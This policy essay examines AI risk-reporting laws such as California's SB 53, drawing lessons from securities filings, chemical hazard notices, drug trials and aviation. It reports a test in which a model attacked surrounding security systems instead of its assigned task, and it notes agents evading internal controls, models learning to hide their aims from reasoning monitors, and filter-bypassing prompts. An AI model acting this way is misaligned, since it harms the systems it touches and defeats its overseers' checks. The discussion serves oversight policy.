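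OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking, one level below Critical, so readers knew that the model was a capable hacker. The rating did not cover whether it would attack the wrong target. After the breach, OpenAI tested for this by giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated setting and checking whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

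If OpenAI had run that test in June and reported the result, officials would have had a clear warning of the danger to outside systems, though it is easier to think of the right test after an accident. The 56% figure shows how much a general hacking score can leave out. A law on specific risks should require companies to report findings like this once they have them.

### Scores across the industry

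Anthropic and OpenAI publish more than many of their competitors, so their reports may give too favourable a picture of the industry. Wider surveys suggest that they do, though the surveys measure somewhat different things.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, gives companies one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, perhaps partly because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies that disclose little. The index also covers many topics besides risk. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, includes a question about how the company acquires training data, such as by crawling the web, licensing data or paying people to create it. A developer could gain points for a thorough answer without revealing anything about biological weapons,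 so the score is a poor guide to whether companies disclose specific risks.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard for a young industry. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most developers could have improved a lot by copying one another.

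Vague wording also weakens SB 53's rule that large developers must follow their frameworks, because it makes commitments hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development.

Governments are not well prepared to receive warnings either. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference survey of public information on 24 countries, found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

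### Whether companies follow their frameworks

The first big dispute over compliance with SB 53 began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as reaching the High level for hacking in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without the protections against misalignment that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could.

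Both readings may have been reasonable, which is the problem with letting a company write the rule. OpenAI's interpretation would mean that readers of the framework could not have known what it required, while the watchdog's would mean that OpenAI broke its promise within weeks of the law taking effect. Stelling and colleagues had noted before the dispute that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, has also said it is unclear whether companies are complying with the law.

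A company can also change its framework before a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic used to set its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons at AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. By August it had raised the threshold to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In the same report, it concluded that its models did not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one, because Anthropic acknowledged that they might already give significant help to people trying to make these weapons.

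The change may be justified, because "significantly help" is vague and could cover a decent textbook. Thezvi expects companies to loosen a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act responsibly when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. He still thinks companies should need much stronger grounds to relax a rule, particularly when a model is about to break it. SB 53 requires companies only to publish a justification for the change.

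Ziosi, Singer and colleagues wrote the Carnegie Endowment's November review of SB 53 mainly as a guide to putting the law into practice, and it does not settle how well companies are complying. They think California will still need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the system of outside evaluation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what companies say about themselves.

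Outside evaluators could check more if they worked inside a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that most have tested models only through the kind of access customers have. Such tests can't reveal that a filter is off for contractors, or that agents have found a way around internal controls. The two trials of inside access so far have been small. At OpenAI, investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days on site and could not question the model involved in the breach. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues want those evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months.

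### What securities filings suggest

Financial researchers have studied the difference between general and specific warnings for much longer. Since 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required most listed companies to disclose their main risks in annual reports and any material changes in quarterly ones. Critics soon complained about boilerplate warnings that would fit almost any company.

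*The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how specific companies' risk sections were. It used software to count the names of people, places and organizations, along with dates, percentages and sums of money, relative to the section's length. "One factory in Taiwan makes 80% of our chips, under a contract that ends in March" would score highly, while "We depend on suppliers who may let us down" would score zero. The stock market reacted more strongly to filings with more specific risk sections, and financial analysts were better able to judge those companies' underlying risk. The study could not randomly assign companies to write more specifically, so other differences between the companies may explain some of these results.

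Later research offers some support for both sides. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared filings from before and after the SEC made risk disclosures compulsory. When disclosure was voluntary, companies at greater risk of lawsuits described more risks, updated them more and wrote more readably. After the rule, other companies' disclosures improved and the gap narrowed, which suggests that a legal duty has the greatest effect on companies that would otherwise disclose little. But Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, found that investors reacted less to new risk disclosures after the 2008 financial crisis, which suggests that compulsory warnings can lose their value over time.

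The comparison with AI is limited because share prices can show whether investors learned anything new from a filing, and no similar measure exists for a report on biological risk. Counting names and numbers would also be a poor way to judge AI reports. Anthropic's August report has 186 pages full of figures and would probably score well, yet it omitted an incident that its own reviewer considered one of the most important.

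Investors and the public also care about different losses. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on November 19, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A billion dollars in damage, enough to count as a catastrophe under SB 53, is less than 0.1% of that valuation. Securities law might not require Anthropic to disclose such a risk unless it also threatened the company's reputation or future sales.

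When a danger does matter to investors, though, securities law is stricter than SB 53 about outdated statements. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, because a company can mislead people by describing a risk as possible when it has already come true. A publicly traded lab that made the virus finding in May would have to consider that ruling before filing its next quarterly report.

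## Whether a reporting duty would reduce testing or produce too many reports

A duty to report specific dangers could lead labs to test their models less, to avoid finding dangers they would have to report. It could also lead them to report so much that officials miss the few findings that matter. Economists have studied the effect on testing in theory, and there is some practical experience from US chemical companies, which have had to report newly discovered dangers since 1977.

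### Why a company might test less

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a market in which many companies each sell a different product. At first, no company knows how much harm its product does. Each company can pay to test its product, at a price that varies by company. Customers know the average harm across all products but can't see whether a particular company has tested its product.

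Suppose 100 companies each sell one product. Half of the products do 2 units of harm each and the other half do 10, so the average is 6. Sixty companies test their products, and 30 of them find that theirs does only 2 units. If disclosure is voluntary, those 30 announce their results and the other 70 companies say nothing. The silent group contains 40 companies that never tested and 30 that are hiding bad results, so its average harm is (40 × 6 + 30 × 10) / 70, or about 7.7. Customers who work this out will pay less for a product whose maker is silent. But they will still treat a product that does 10 units of harm as if it did 7.7, because they can't tell its maker from the companies that never tested.

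If a law makes companies disclose whatever they find, a company with a bad result can no longer stay silent. Customers can then assume that a silent company didn't test, so they expect the average harm of 6 from it. Testing becomes less attractive for two reasons. A company that finds a harm of 10 must disclose it, whereas without the law it could have stayed silent and customers would have expected 7.7. And if a company doesn't test, customers now expect a harm of 6 from it instead of 7.7. Polinsky and Shavell show that in their model the law always makes testing less valuable to the company, so fewer companies test.

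They conclude that either rule can be better for society, because compulsory disclosure makes more use of the tests that companies run, while voluntary disclosure leads companies to run more tests. But under voluntary disclosure, companies keep bad results to themselves, so the public benefits from the extra tests only when the results are good. The model is therefore less discouraging about compulsory disclosure if the main aim is to warn the public. If a disclosure law cut the number of companies that test from 60 to 40, and half of those tests found a danger, the public would hear about 20 dangerous products, compared with none before.

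The model also leaves out repairs, because Polinsky and Shavell assume that a company decides how carefully to make its product before it learns how harmful the product is. An AI lab can retrain a model or add a filter after a bad test, and it may do so without telling anyone. A lab that stopped testing would leave in place dangers it could have fixed, so the loss from reduced testing could be larger than the model suggests.

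The result is different if a company has to pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers then expect full compensation and stop worrying about the risk, so compulsory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same amount of testing. The company may even want to publicize bad news if customers can take precautions that reduce what it has to pay. If it pays only when it has been careless, it takes enough care to avoid paying, and the original problem returns.

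AI developers are far from having to pay for all the harm their models might do. Most victims of a biological attack would not be the developer's customers, they might never learn which model the attacker had used, and damages cannot compensate those who died. So it would be unwise to rely on liability to keep labs testing.

### When a test is worth running

A simpler example shows how large the effect might be. All the figures are invented, in millions of dollars. A lab is considering a test that costs 1 and has a 10% chance of finding a hazard. If the lab finds the hazard, it saves 30 in future liability and spends 5 on the repair. The test is worth:

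0.1 × (30 − 5) − 1 = 1.5

The lab runs the test. Now suppose that the law requires it to report any hazard it finds, and that each report costs it 20 in legal fees, lost sales and unwelcome attention:

0.1 × (30 − 5 − 20) − 1 = −0.5

If a reporting duty leads a lab to stop testing, the hazard stays in the model and nobody receives a report. This is worse for the public than having no reporting law, because without the law the lab would have kept testing. Legislators could respond by making reporting less burdensome or by requiring labs to run the test.

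| Rule | Value of testing to the lab | Value of not testing | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 1.5 | 0 | Tests, and repairs the hazard quietly |
| Duty to report, at a cost of 20 | −0.5 | 0 | Doesn't test |
| Duty to report, at a cost of 10 | 0.5 | 0 | Tests, repairs and reports |
| Duty to report at a cost of 20, and an expected fine of 2 for skipping the test | −0.5 | −2 | Tests, repairs and reports |

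The lab keeps testing as long as a report costs it less than 15, so reporting can cost the lab something without stopping the testing. But the duty discourages some tests much more than others. Without it, the lab would run any test with more than a 4% chance of finding a hazard. When a report costs 20, the lab runs only tests with more than a 20% chance. It drops the tests least likely to find a hazard, and a lab that skips those is unlikely to discover a danger that nobody had thought of.

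Labs have other reasons to test. They need to know what a model can do before they can sell it, and many of their employees care about safety. SB 53 also requires large developers to run any tests they promise in their own frameworks. But these reasons are weaker for tedious searches that produce nothing a lab can sell. Anthropic learned about its January break-in only when it reviewed old records in August, and no law required that review.

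Arnold and Llerena see the same problem in AI reporting laws. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the company has a reason to do them badly or skip them. SB 53 has this weakness because it sets no minimum. A lab could also keep testing but record less. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites research that found companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear the records will be used in court.

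### How many reports are too many

The opposite worry is that the law will bring in too many reports. Suppose that the labs make 1,000 findings a year about their models and only 5 of them matter. A broadly worded trigger catches 80% of the important findings and 10% of the other 995:

5 × 0.8 + 995 × 0.1 = 4 + 99.5, or about 104 reports

Officials would have to read about 26 reports to find one that mattered. If better wording caught only 1% of the unimportant findings, the total would fall sharply:

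5 × 0.8 + 995 × 0.01 = 4 + 9.95, or about 14 reports

More than a quarter of the reports would then be important. Doctors have the same trouble when they screen for a rare disease. Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms because so few people have the disease.

Still, two experts could review 104 reports in a year, even if each report took one of them a full week. Delay would be a bigger problem than the total workload, because an urgent report might wait for months behind trivial ones. A reviewer who has just read 25 false alarms may also not read the next report very carefully. A quick first look at each report on the day it arrived would prevent much of this.

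*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends starting with narrow criteria and widening them later, because reporting systems in other fields have sometimes risked "drowning signal in noise". It also notes that the federal cybersecurity agency expects to spend billions of dollars over ten years on compulsory reports of cyber incidents, although it thinks the benefits probably far exceed the cost. Starting with narrow criteria makes sense for a system that also takes complaints from the public, as the working group proposed, because AI companies have hundreds of millions of users. The advice is less persuasive when only a handful of labs are reporting, and only on their own test results.

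Requiring labs to report near misses could greatly increase the number of reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a duty to report all of them would produce at least 100 times as many reports as a duty limited to major harm. Representative Moran's bill avoids most of these extra reports by covering only near misses in which serious harm was likely.

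### Chemical companies' reports since 1977

The closest existing model for a specific-risk report is section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* says Congress was concerned that manufacturers had not promptly disclosed dangers, such as evidence that vinyl chloride gave workers a rare liver cancer.

A company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must "immediately inform" the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that preliminary data can be enough and that the company should not wait for an exhaustive assessment or weigh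 the chemical's benefits. More serious effects require less evidence of exposure. If a chemical causes cancer or birth defects in animals, the company should consider reporting at once, even if the chemical is still in research and the company believes nobody is exposed.

Under a rule like this, a lab could not withhold the virus finding on the grounds that few customers were likely to misuse the model.

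EPA used to interpret "immediately" as within 15 working days, and in 2003 it extended the deadline to 30 calendar days. A company must telephone as soon as it learns of a contamination emergency. Follow-up information is also due within 30 days, unless EPA has allowed more time.

The number of reports has been manageable. EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* counts 25,222 initial notices from January 1977 to mid-December 2025, or a little over 500 a year. From 2022 to 2024, about 35 companies a year sent an average total of 552 notices, roughly 16 each. EPA estimates that each notice takes a company about 50 hours and costs about $5,000, so the industry spends about $2.8 million a year.

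It is hard to tell whether section 8(e) has discouraged testing. EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) raised its estimate from 343 notices a year to 552, so companies are still finding hazards. But nobody knows how many tests they would have run without the duty to report. Section 8(e) does not require companies to look for hazards, and EPA rarely made them test chemicals in its early years. In 1991 GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that EPA had received health and environmental test results for only 22 chemicals since 1976. In 2005 GAO's *Chemical Regulation* found that the law generally left EPA with the slow and costly job of obtaining data on existing chemicals.

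Toxicity tests are expensive, so companies had a reason to avoid them even without a duty to report, and that duty may not have caused the gaps. Still, the gaps show that a duty to report can't make up for a shortage of tests.

### Findings that companies kept back

In enforcement cases around 1990, EPA found that some companies had obtained evidence of serious health effects but had not reported it, because they weighed it against other evidence and wrongly discounted it. An AI lab could easily do the same with one alarming test result and five reassuring ones.

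Some companies also told EPA that its very high penalties discouraged them from reviewing their old studies. Polinsky and Shavell later modelled this kind of disincentive. In 1991 EPA responded with a partial safe harbour, a rule that limits the punishment for those who come forward. A company could sign up to search its files and hand over everything it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. A company with 1,000 unreported animal studies would pay $1 million, instead of the $6 million it would owe without the cap. EPA warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not sign up.

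By 1996 EPA had reached settlements with 123 companies. This is good evidence that companies will come forward when they know in advance what it will cost them, and it also suggests that many had been breaking the law.

In the best-known failure, which came to light later, DuPont had information from as early as 1981 about the risks of PFOA, a chemical used to make some Teflon products, and did not report it as section 8(e) required. In the settlement that EPA (2005) announced, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. Seven of the eight counts concerned section 8(e). The penalty was the largest civil administrative one EPA had ever obtained, but it came to about $430,000 for each year since 1981, which is not much for a company of DuPont's size.

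### What happened to the reports

EPA has had trouble keeping up with the notices it does receive. The Intercept (2021) reported that the agency had published only one since the beginning of 2019, although companies had sent at least 1,240. It had published 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018. EPA released the missing notices in November 2022 and promised to publish new ones almost as soon as they arrived (EPA 2022). JD Supra reports more than 3,300 previously unpublished notices from 2019 to 2021.

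Publishing the notices did not mean officials had dealt with them. On October 10, 2025, EPA announced it had cleared "an extensive backlog" of notices awaiting review and routing to the right offices, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Announces Clearance of Backlog of Chemical Risk Notifications*. Yet in its 2026 request to renew the program, EPA wrote that it reviews all notices shortly after they arrive.

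EPA seems to have neglected the notices rather than received too many to handle. It estimates that handling them takes its staff 3,963 hours a year, about two full-time jobs. An agency with thousands of employees could have assigned two more people to them if it had considered the notices important enough.

EPA uses the notices to choose which chemicals to examine more closely, and some notices have led to public advisories. Many companies have told EPA that their findings led them to warn workers and customers, change labels or manufacturing methods, or stop making a chemical, temporarily or permanently. These are the companies' own accounts, and some companies would probably have acted anyway. But having to write to a regulator about a danger may well make managers take it more seriously, even if the regulator does nothing.

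Companies still complain that they don't know what to report. In comments reproduced in EPA's *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal*, the manufacturer 3M called many parts of the guidance ambiguous and asked for proper regulations. EPA accepted that its 2003 guidance was due for an update and planned to publish a draft in 2026. A gap of more than twenty years is a problem for chemicals, and AI guidance would need updating much more often, since even guidance from 2023 would be of little use now.

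### Drugs, cars, data breaches and aircraft

Drug trials combine a duty to report with a duty to test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule that Polinsky and Shavell quote required companies to report any adverse experience with a trial drug that was "both serious and unexpected", and any result from animal tests that suggested a significant risk to people in the trial. Companies normally have 15 days to report, or seven if an unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening. In 2010 the FDA narrowed the rule to reactions that the drug might plausibly have caused, because many of the reports it received were not useful.

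A drug company can't respond to this rule by giving up trials, because it needs them to get the drug approved. No US law requires AI labs to get their models approved through testing.

The word "unexpected" is also easier to apply to drugs. Before a trial, the company lists the side effects it already knows about, so anyone can check whether a reported one is on the list. AI labs have no comparable list, and much of what a new model does is unexpected in some way. A law that used this word as its only test would produce many trivial reports.

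Vague rules are easy to evade. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, the US road safety regulator did not make clear which documents about defects car manufacturers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave misleading answers and argued that problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled its cars for the problem the regulator had identified.

Precise rules can have loopholes too. Some states required companies to report stolen data but exempted encrypted data. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the hackers had also taken the encryption key and could read the data. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A requirement to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful.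 This is some of the best evidence that a reporting law can reduce harm.

Aviation is the usual example of reporting without punishment. Since 1975, pilots and others have sent more than two million reports to a voluntary system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The railway regulator copied the idea with NASA's help, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined.

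*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* questions whether the aviation model would suit AI, because AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. The small number of labs makes any refusal to take part more serious. If one of five leading labs stayed out of a voluntary system, officials would get no reports from a fifth of them, and the missing lab might well be the one with the most to hide.

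### A workable trigger for AI

Chemical companies each file about 16 notices a year. If AI developers filed at the same rate, the 5 to 15 companies that the European Union's code of practice was written for would send between 80 and 240 reports a year. Five specialists could handle them even if each report took a full week of expert time. So the worry about too many reports seems exaggerated for large labs, provided the government hires the specialists before the reports start to arrive.

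The extra reports from a broad trigger would also cost little compared with the damage they could help prevent. Suppose that narrowing the trigger would save 90 trivial reports a year but lose one important one. At $5,000 each, the 90 reports would cost companies $450,000. Reports on AI might take ten times as much work, which would raise the cost to $4.5 million. The state laws count $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe, so the broader trigger would be worthwhile if the important report had a one-in-200 chance of leading someone to prevent a catastrophe. This estimate leaves out lawsuits and lost sales, but few of those would follow from a trivial finding.

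The reporting trigger will still be harder to write for AI than for chemicals. Toxicologists broadly agree that tumours in laboratory animals are a warning sign, and EPA can tell companies to report them. Nobody has an equally settled list of warning signs for AI models. The best approach is probably the one EPA uses, a general standard supplemented by named findings that companies must always report. Legislators could do this by combining Moran's list with Arnold and Llerena's broader test, and have an agency revise the list at least once a year.

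### Requiring labs to look

Polinsky and Shavell note that their dilemma would disappear if the government could regulate testing perfectly, because companies could no longer avoid bad news by not testing. The government can't do that, and they give examples of the limits of existing rules. Bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

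A fixed list of AI tests would have the same gaps, and labs would soon train models to pass those tests. A better rule would list the dangers that a lab must investigate and set a standard for the investigation. The European code already does this, and OpenAI's monitoring proposal would do something similar for incidents.

Labs should also have to report periodically which tests they ran, including those that found nothing, so that officials could ask about any missing tests. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports, partly because they save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a release.

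*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests a different incentive to test, which is to excuse developers from some compulsory reports if they test enough before release and publish a summary. But this could excuse the company in the virus case from reporting, since it had tested its model before release. A developer that has tested well deserves fewer routine forms, but it should still have to report a danger that its tests missed.

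### Protecting the report without excusing the danger

A safe harbour makes reporting less damaging to a lab, like the cut from 20 to 10 in the worked example. In a survey of healthcare providers cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if nobody could demand the reports in a lawsuit. Moran's bill gives AI developers similar protection. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine their reports and remove names, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. That could work for sharing general lessons, but officials who receive the virus finding need to know which model it concerns. With so few labs, they could often guess the company anyway.

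The protection should not cover liability for the harm itself. If reporting a hazard cancelled the 30 of liability in the example, the lab would have no financial reason to spend 5 on the repair. It could report the hazard, leave it in the model and let other people bear the damage. A good safe harbour would stop a plaintiff from using the report as evidence but leave the lab liable if it knew about the danger and did nothing.

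A lab could also run the test, fix what it can and say nothing, since even a well-protected report costs money. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state has some chance of finding out what a company knows. Whether hiding a finding is cheaper than reporting it then depends on that chance and on the fine. In the worked example, a report costs $20 million, so a fine of $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for a violation, would not persuade the lab to report even if it was certain to be caught. Moran's bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day. At that maximum, if the lab thought it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the expected fine would exceed the cost of reporting after 100 days, or after 50 days if a safe harbour cut that cost to $10 million.

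## Whether specific reports would expose secrets or dangerous knowledge

If a lab reports exactly how a model helps with a virus, officials could use the report to prevent an attack, but someone else who read it could use it to plan one. The Governor's 2025 working group thought that developers could publish general details about their models' risks without weakening security, especially if other models had already shown the same risks. It wanted developers to take more care with "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities", including by giving advance notice to those able to fix them.

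CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet quoted that passage against SB 53 in their joint letter, reprinted in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025). They argued that the working group had warned against the level of disclosure in the bill's internal-use summaries. But the group was advising companies to warn the people who could fix a flaw before telling everyone else. A confidential filing with one state office is compatible with that advice.

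### The case for secrecy

The worry is still serious, because the details that make a report useful to officials can also help an attacker. In the hypothetical virus report, an official would learn that a new style of prompt gets past the company's filters in 23 of 40 attempts, and that the company has blocked only that style. An attacker who read this would know which model to use and that a variation on the prompt might still work. The report leaves out the prompts, but attackers will search harder for them if they know they exist.

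Nobody can take back a published report. A company can fix a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. If the same prompts worked on an open-weight model, publishing the finding would draw attention to a danger that nobody could fully remove.

A foreign intelligence service could learn from specific reports which lab had the model most worth stealing, and perhaps which of that lab's security controls was weakest. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies also consider whether a misbehaving AI system might read the reports. Such a system could learn how its developer monitors it.

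Keeping reports confidential doesn't fully answer these objections. The three business groups warned that cybercriminals and foreign adversaries might target the information at Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, and that without "ironclad safeguards" the bill could make people less safe. An attacker who would otherwise have to break into five labs might find the most dangerous discoveries of all five in one place. This is a good reason to limit what the office stores, but a weaker reason to exempt labs from reporting to it at all.

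### Four kinds of sensitive information

How much secrecy a report needs depends on what is in it. Delaney and colleagues cite a trial in which Anthropic measured how much Mythos Preview, without its safeguards, helped people with virology protocols, compared with using an older model, Opus 4.6, or working without AI. An attacker would learn fairly little from the size of the improvement, particularly as the public cannot use that version of the model, but could learn a lot from the model's answers. Officials, other labs and companies that sell synthetic DNA need to know about the capability, but only a few expert reviewers need to read the answers.

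An unpatched weakness is more urgent. Mythos Preview can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and a criminal who got the details of one could use it the same day. The software's maker needs every detail immediately, while most other people need only the patched version. Secrecy matters a great deal, but only until users have installed the patch. A weakness in an AI model's own filters may last longer, because blocking one prompt doesn't show how many others would work.

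Failures of oversight are often much safer to publish. At least twice, Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own written reasoning, affecting Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Developers read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and a model penalized for what it writes there may learn to hide its aims. An outsider could do little harm with this information, while other labs could check their training for the same mistake. A failure that is still going on is riskier to publish. If Anthropic had announced in 2025 that its contractors' platforms had no biological filters, a malicious contractor could have exploited the gap.

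The last kind is the trade secret. Elon Musk's company xAI maintains that its training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A rival could use information about them to improve its own models, which would cost xAI money but endanger hardly anyone. An official dealing with a finding about a virus would rarely need that information.

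But some evidence about risk is also commercially valuable. Delaney and colleagues' template includes how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach a given level of performance. Officials could use that figure as an early sign that AI progress was speeding up, and competitors would want it too.

A sensible reporting law could divide the information roughly like this:

| Information | Public at once | Public later | Only for people who need it |
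|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related capability | Any withdrawal of an earlier safety claim | Test scores and filter failure rates, after repairs | Prompts and answers |
| Unpatched weakness | The number of serious flaws found | Technical details, once most users have the repair | A working attack |
| Failure of oversight | A past failure that the company has fixed | A current failure, once the company has fixed it | Details of current monitoring |
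| Trade secret | The fact that the company left something out, and why | Usually nothing more | Figures that officials need to judge the risk |

### Redactions, confidential filing and delay

Under SB 53, a company may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must keep the unredacted version for five years.

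The business groups preferred not to require developers to disclose any sensitive information, but then readers wouldn't know that anything was missing and couldn't ask about it. The bigger weakness is that nobody outside the company routinely compares the two versions, even when the company has withheld an entire incident, as Anthropic did in its August risk report.

These redaction rules cover what companies publish. Delaney and colleagues argue that a company should not withhold important safety information from a regulator with suitable legal authority solely because it is confidential.

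Confidential filing works only if few people have access. Suppose each person who can read a report has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With n readers, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That comes to about 5% for five readers, 18% for 20 and 87% for 200. SB 53's restriction to staff with a specific need to know therefore serves a purpose, but it can also keep a report from someone who would have known what to do with it.

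Money is also a concern. The Assembly Appropriations Committee expected Cal OES's work under SB 53 to cost perhaps a few million dollars a year, plus possibly large one-time costs for extra work and computer systems. That isn't much for an office that might have to keep out foreign intelligence services. It would be cheaper to protect the most dangerous material by leaving it at the company, as in the virus report, so that hackers who stole the report from Cal OES wouldn't get the prompts and answers.

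California's public records exemption keeps journalists and rivals from obtaining these files through records requests, but it doesn't protect the files from hackers. The exemption covers incident reports, internal-use assessments and reports from covered employees, but not reports of dangers that have caused no incident, because SB 53 doesn't require those. A company that volunteered the virus finding to Cal OES today would have to rely on some other exemption in the records law. Any new reporting duty should come with its own exemption, or companies will have a good reason to write as little as possible.

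Officials can also publish totals without names. Cal OES will do this in its yearly incident reports, which start in 2027. CalMatters points out that the public therefore won't learn which models posed the threats. Totals may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but they won't help a hospital decide which model to trust.

Delaying publication would be more useful for most findings. Officials could set a date for publishing the details and postpone it only if the company showed that it needed more time to fix the problem. The company would then have a reason to hurry, and could not keep an embarrassing finding secret indefinitely.

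Advance notice works best when somebody can repair the flaw. Arnold and Llerena want the government to be able to warn vulnerable companies, since one software flaw can affect many of them. In the virus case, officials could give the prompts to a few trusted testers at other labs. Each warning also increases the number of people who could leak the finding, so officials would have to choose recipients carefully.

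### What secrecy costs

SB 53 lets Cal OES and the Attorney General send incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, provided they strongly consider the risks to security and trade secrets. The act does not list internal-use summaries among the material they may send. It does not expressly forbid sharing those summaries, but a cautious state lawyer might well conclude from the need-to-know rule that Cal OES should not share them.

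This could leave out the people best able to respond. Arnold and Llerena think assessments of unreleased models may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security. They also note that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. If the United States had such an agreement, federal officials might have a clearer legal route to a finding filed with the EU than to one filed with California.

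Secrecy also excludes outside experts. After the Hugging Face breach, academics, online sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors asked many of the questions that helped people understand what had happened. Arnold and Llerena observe that most of these experts work outside government. Experts outside government could not have asked such questions about a confidential filing.

Companies are unlikely to make up for this voluntarily. Rishi Bommasani told CalMatters that only three of 13 companies his group had studied regularly carried out incident reporting. He also thinks SB 53's effectiveness depends heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources. But if all the reports are secret, the public can't easily tell whether an agency is doing its job. Outsiders could see that EPA had stopped publishing chemical notices because it used to publish hundreds a year. If Cal OES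 received the virus finding and did nothing, outsiders might never know. Cal OES could reduce this problem by publishing how many reports it received and how quickly it reviewed them, without describing the dangers.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies can rely on it too. Judges test a disclosure law more or less severely depending on the kind of speech involved:

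- Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored law. Most laws fail.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts often use for commercial speech, the state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without burdening much more speech than necessary.
- Under the lenient *Zauderer* test, the state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

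The last test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements that could mislead clients about fees. A commentator at AEI argues that the facts of that case were radically different from those in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the leading case on compelled reports by technology companies in California.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social media company X challenged AB 587, a California law that required social media companies to report to the state twice a year. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the reports had to cover how companies defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how much content they had flagged. The trial judge applied the lenient test and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed. It held that the reports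 were not commercial speech and that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny.

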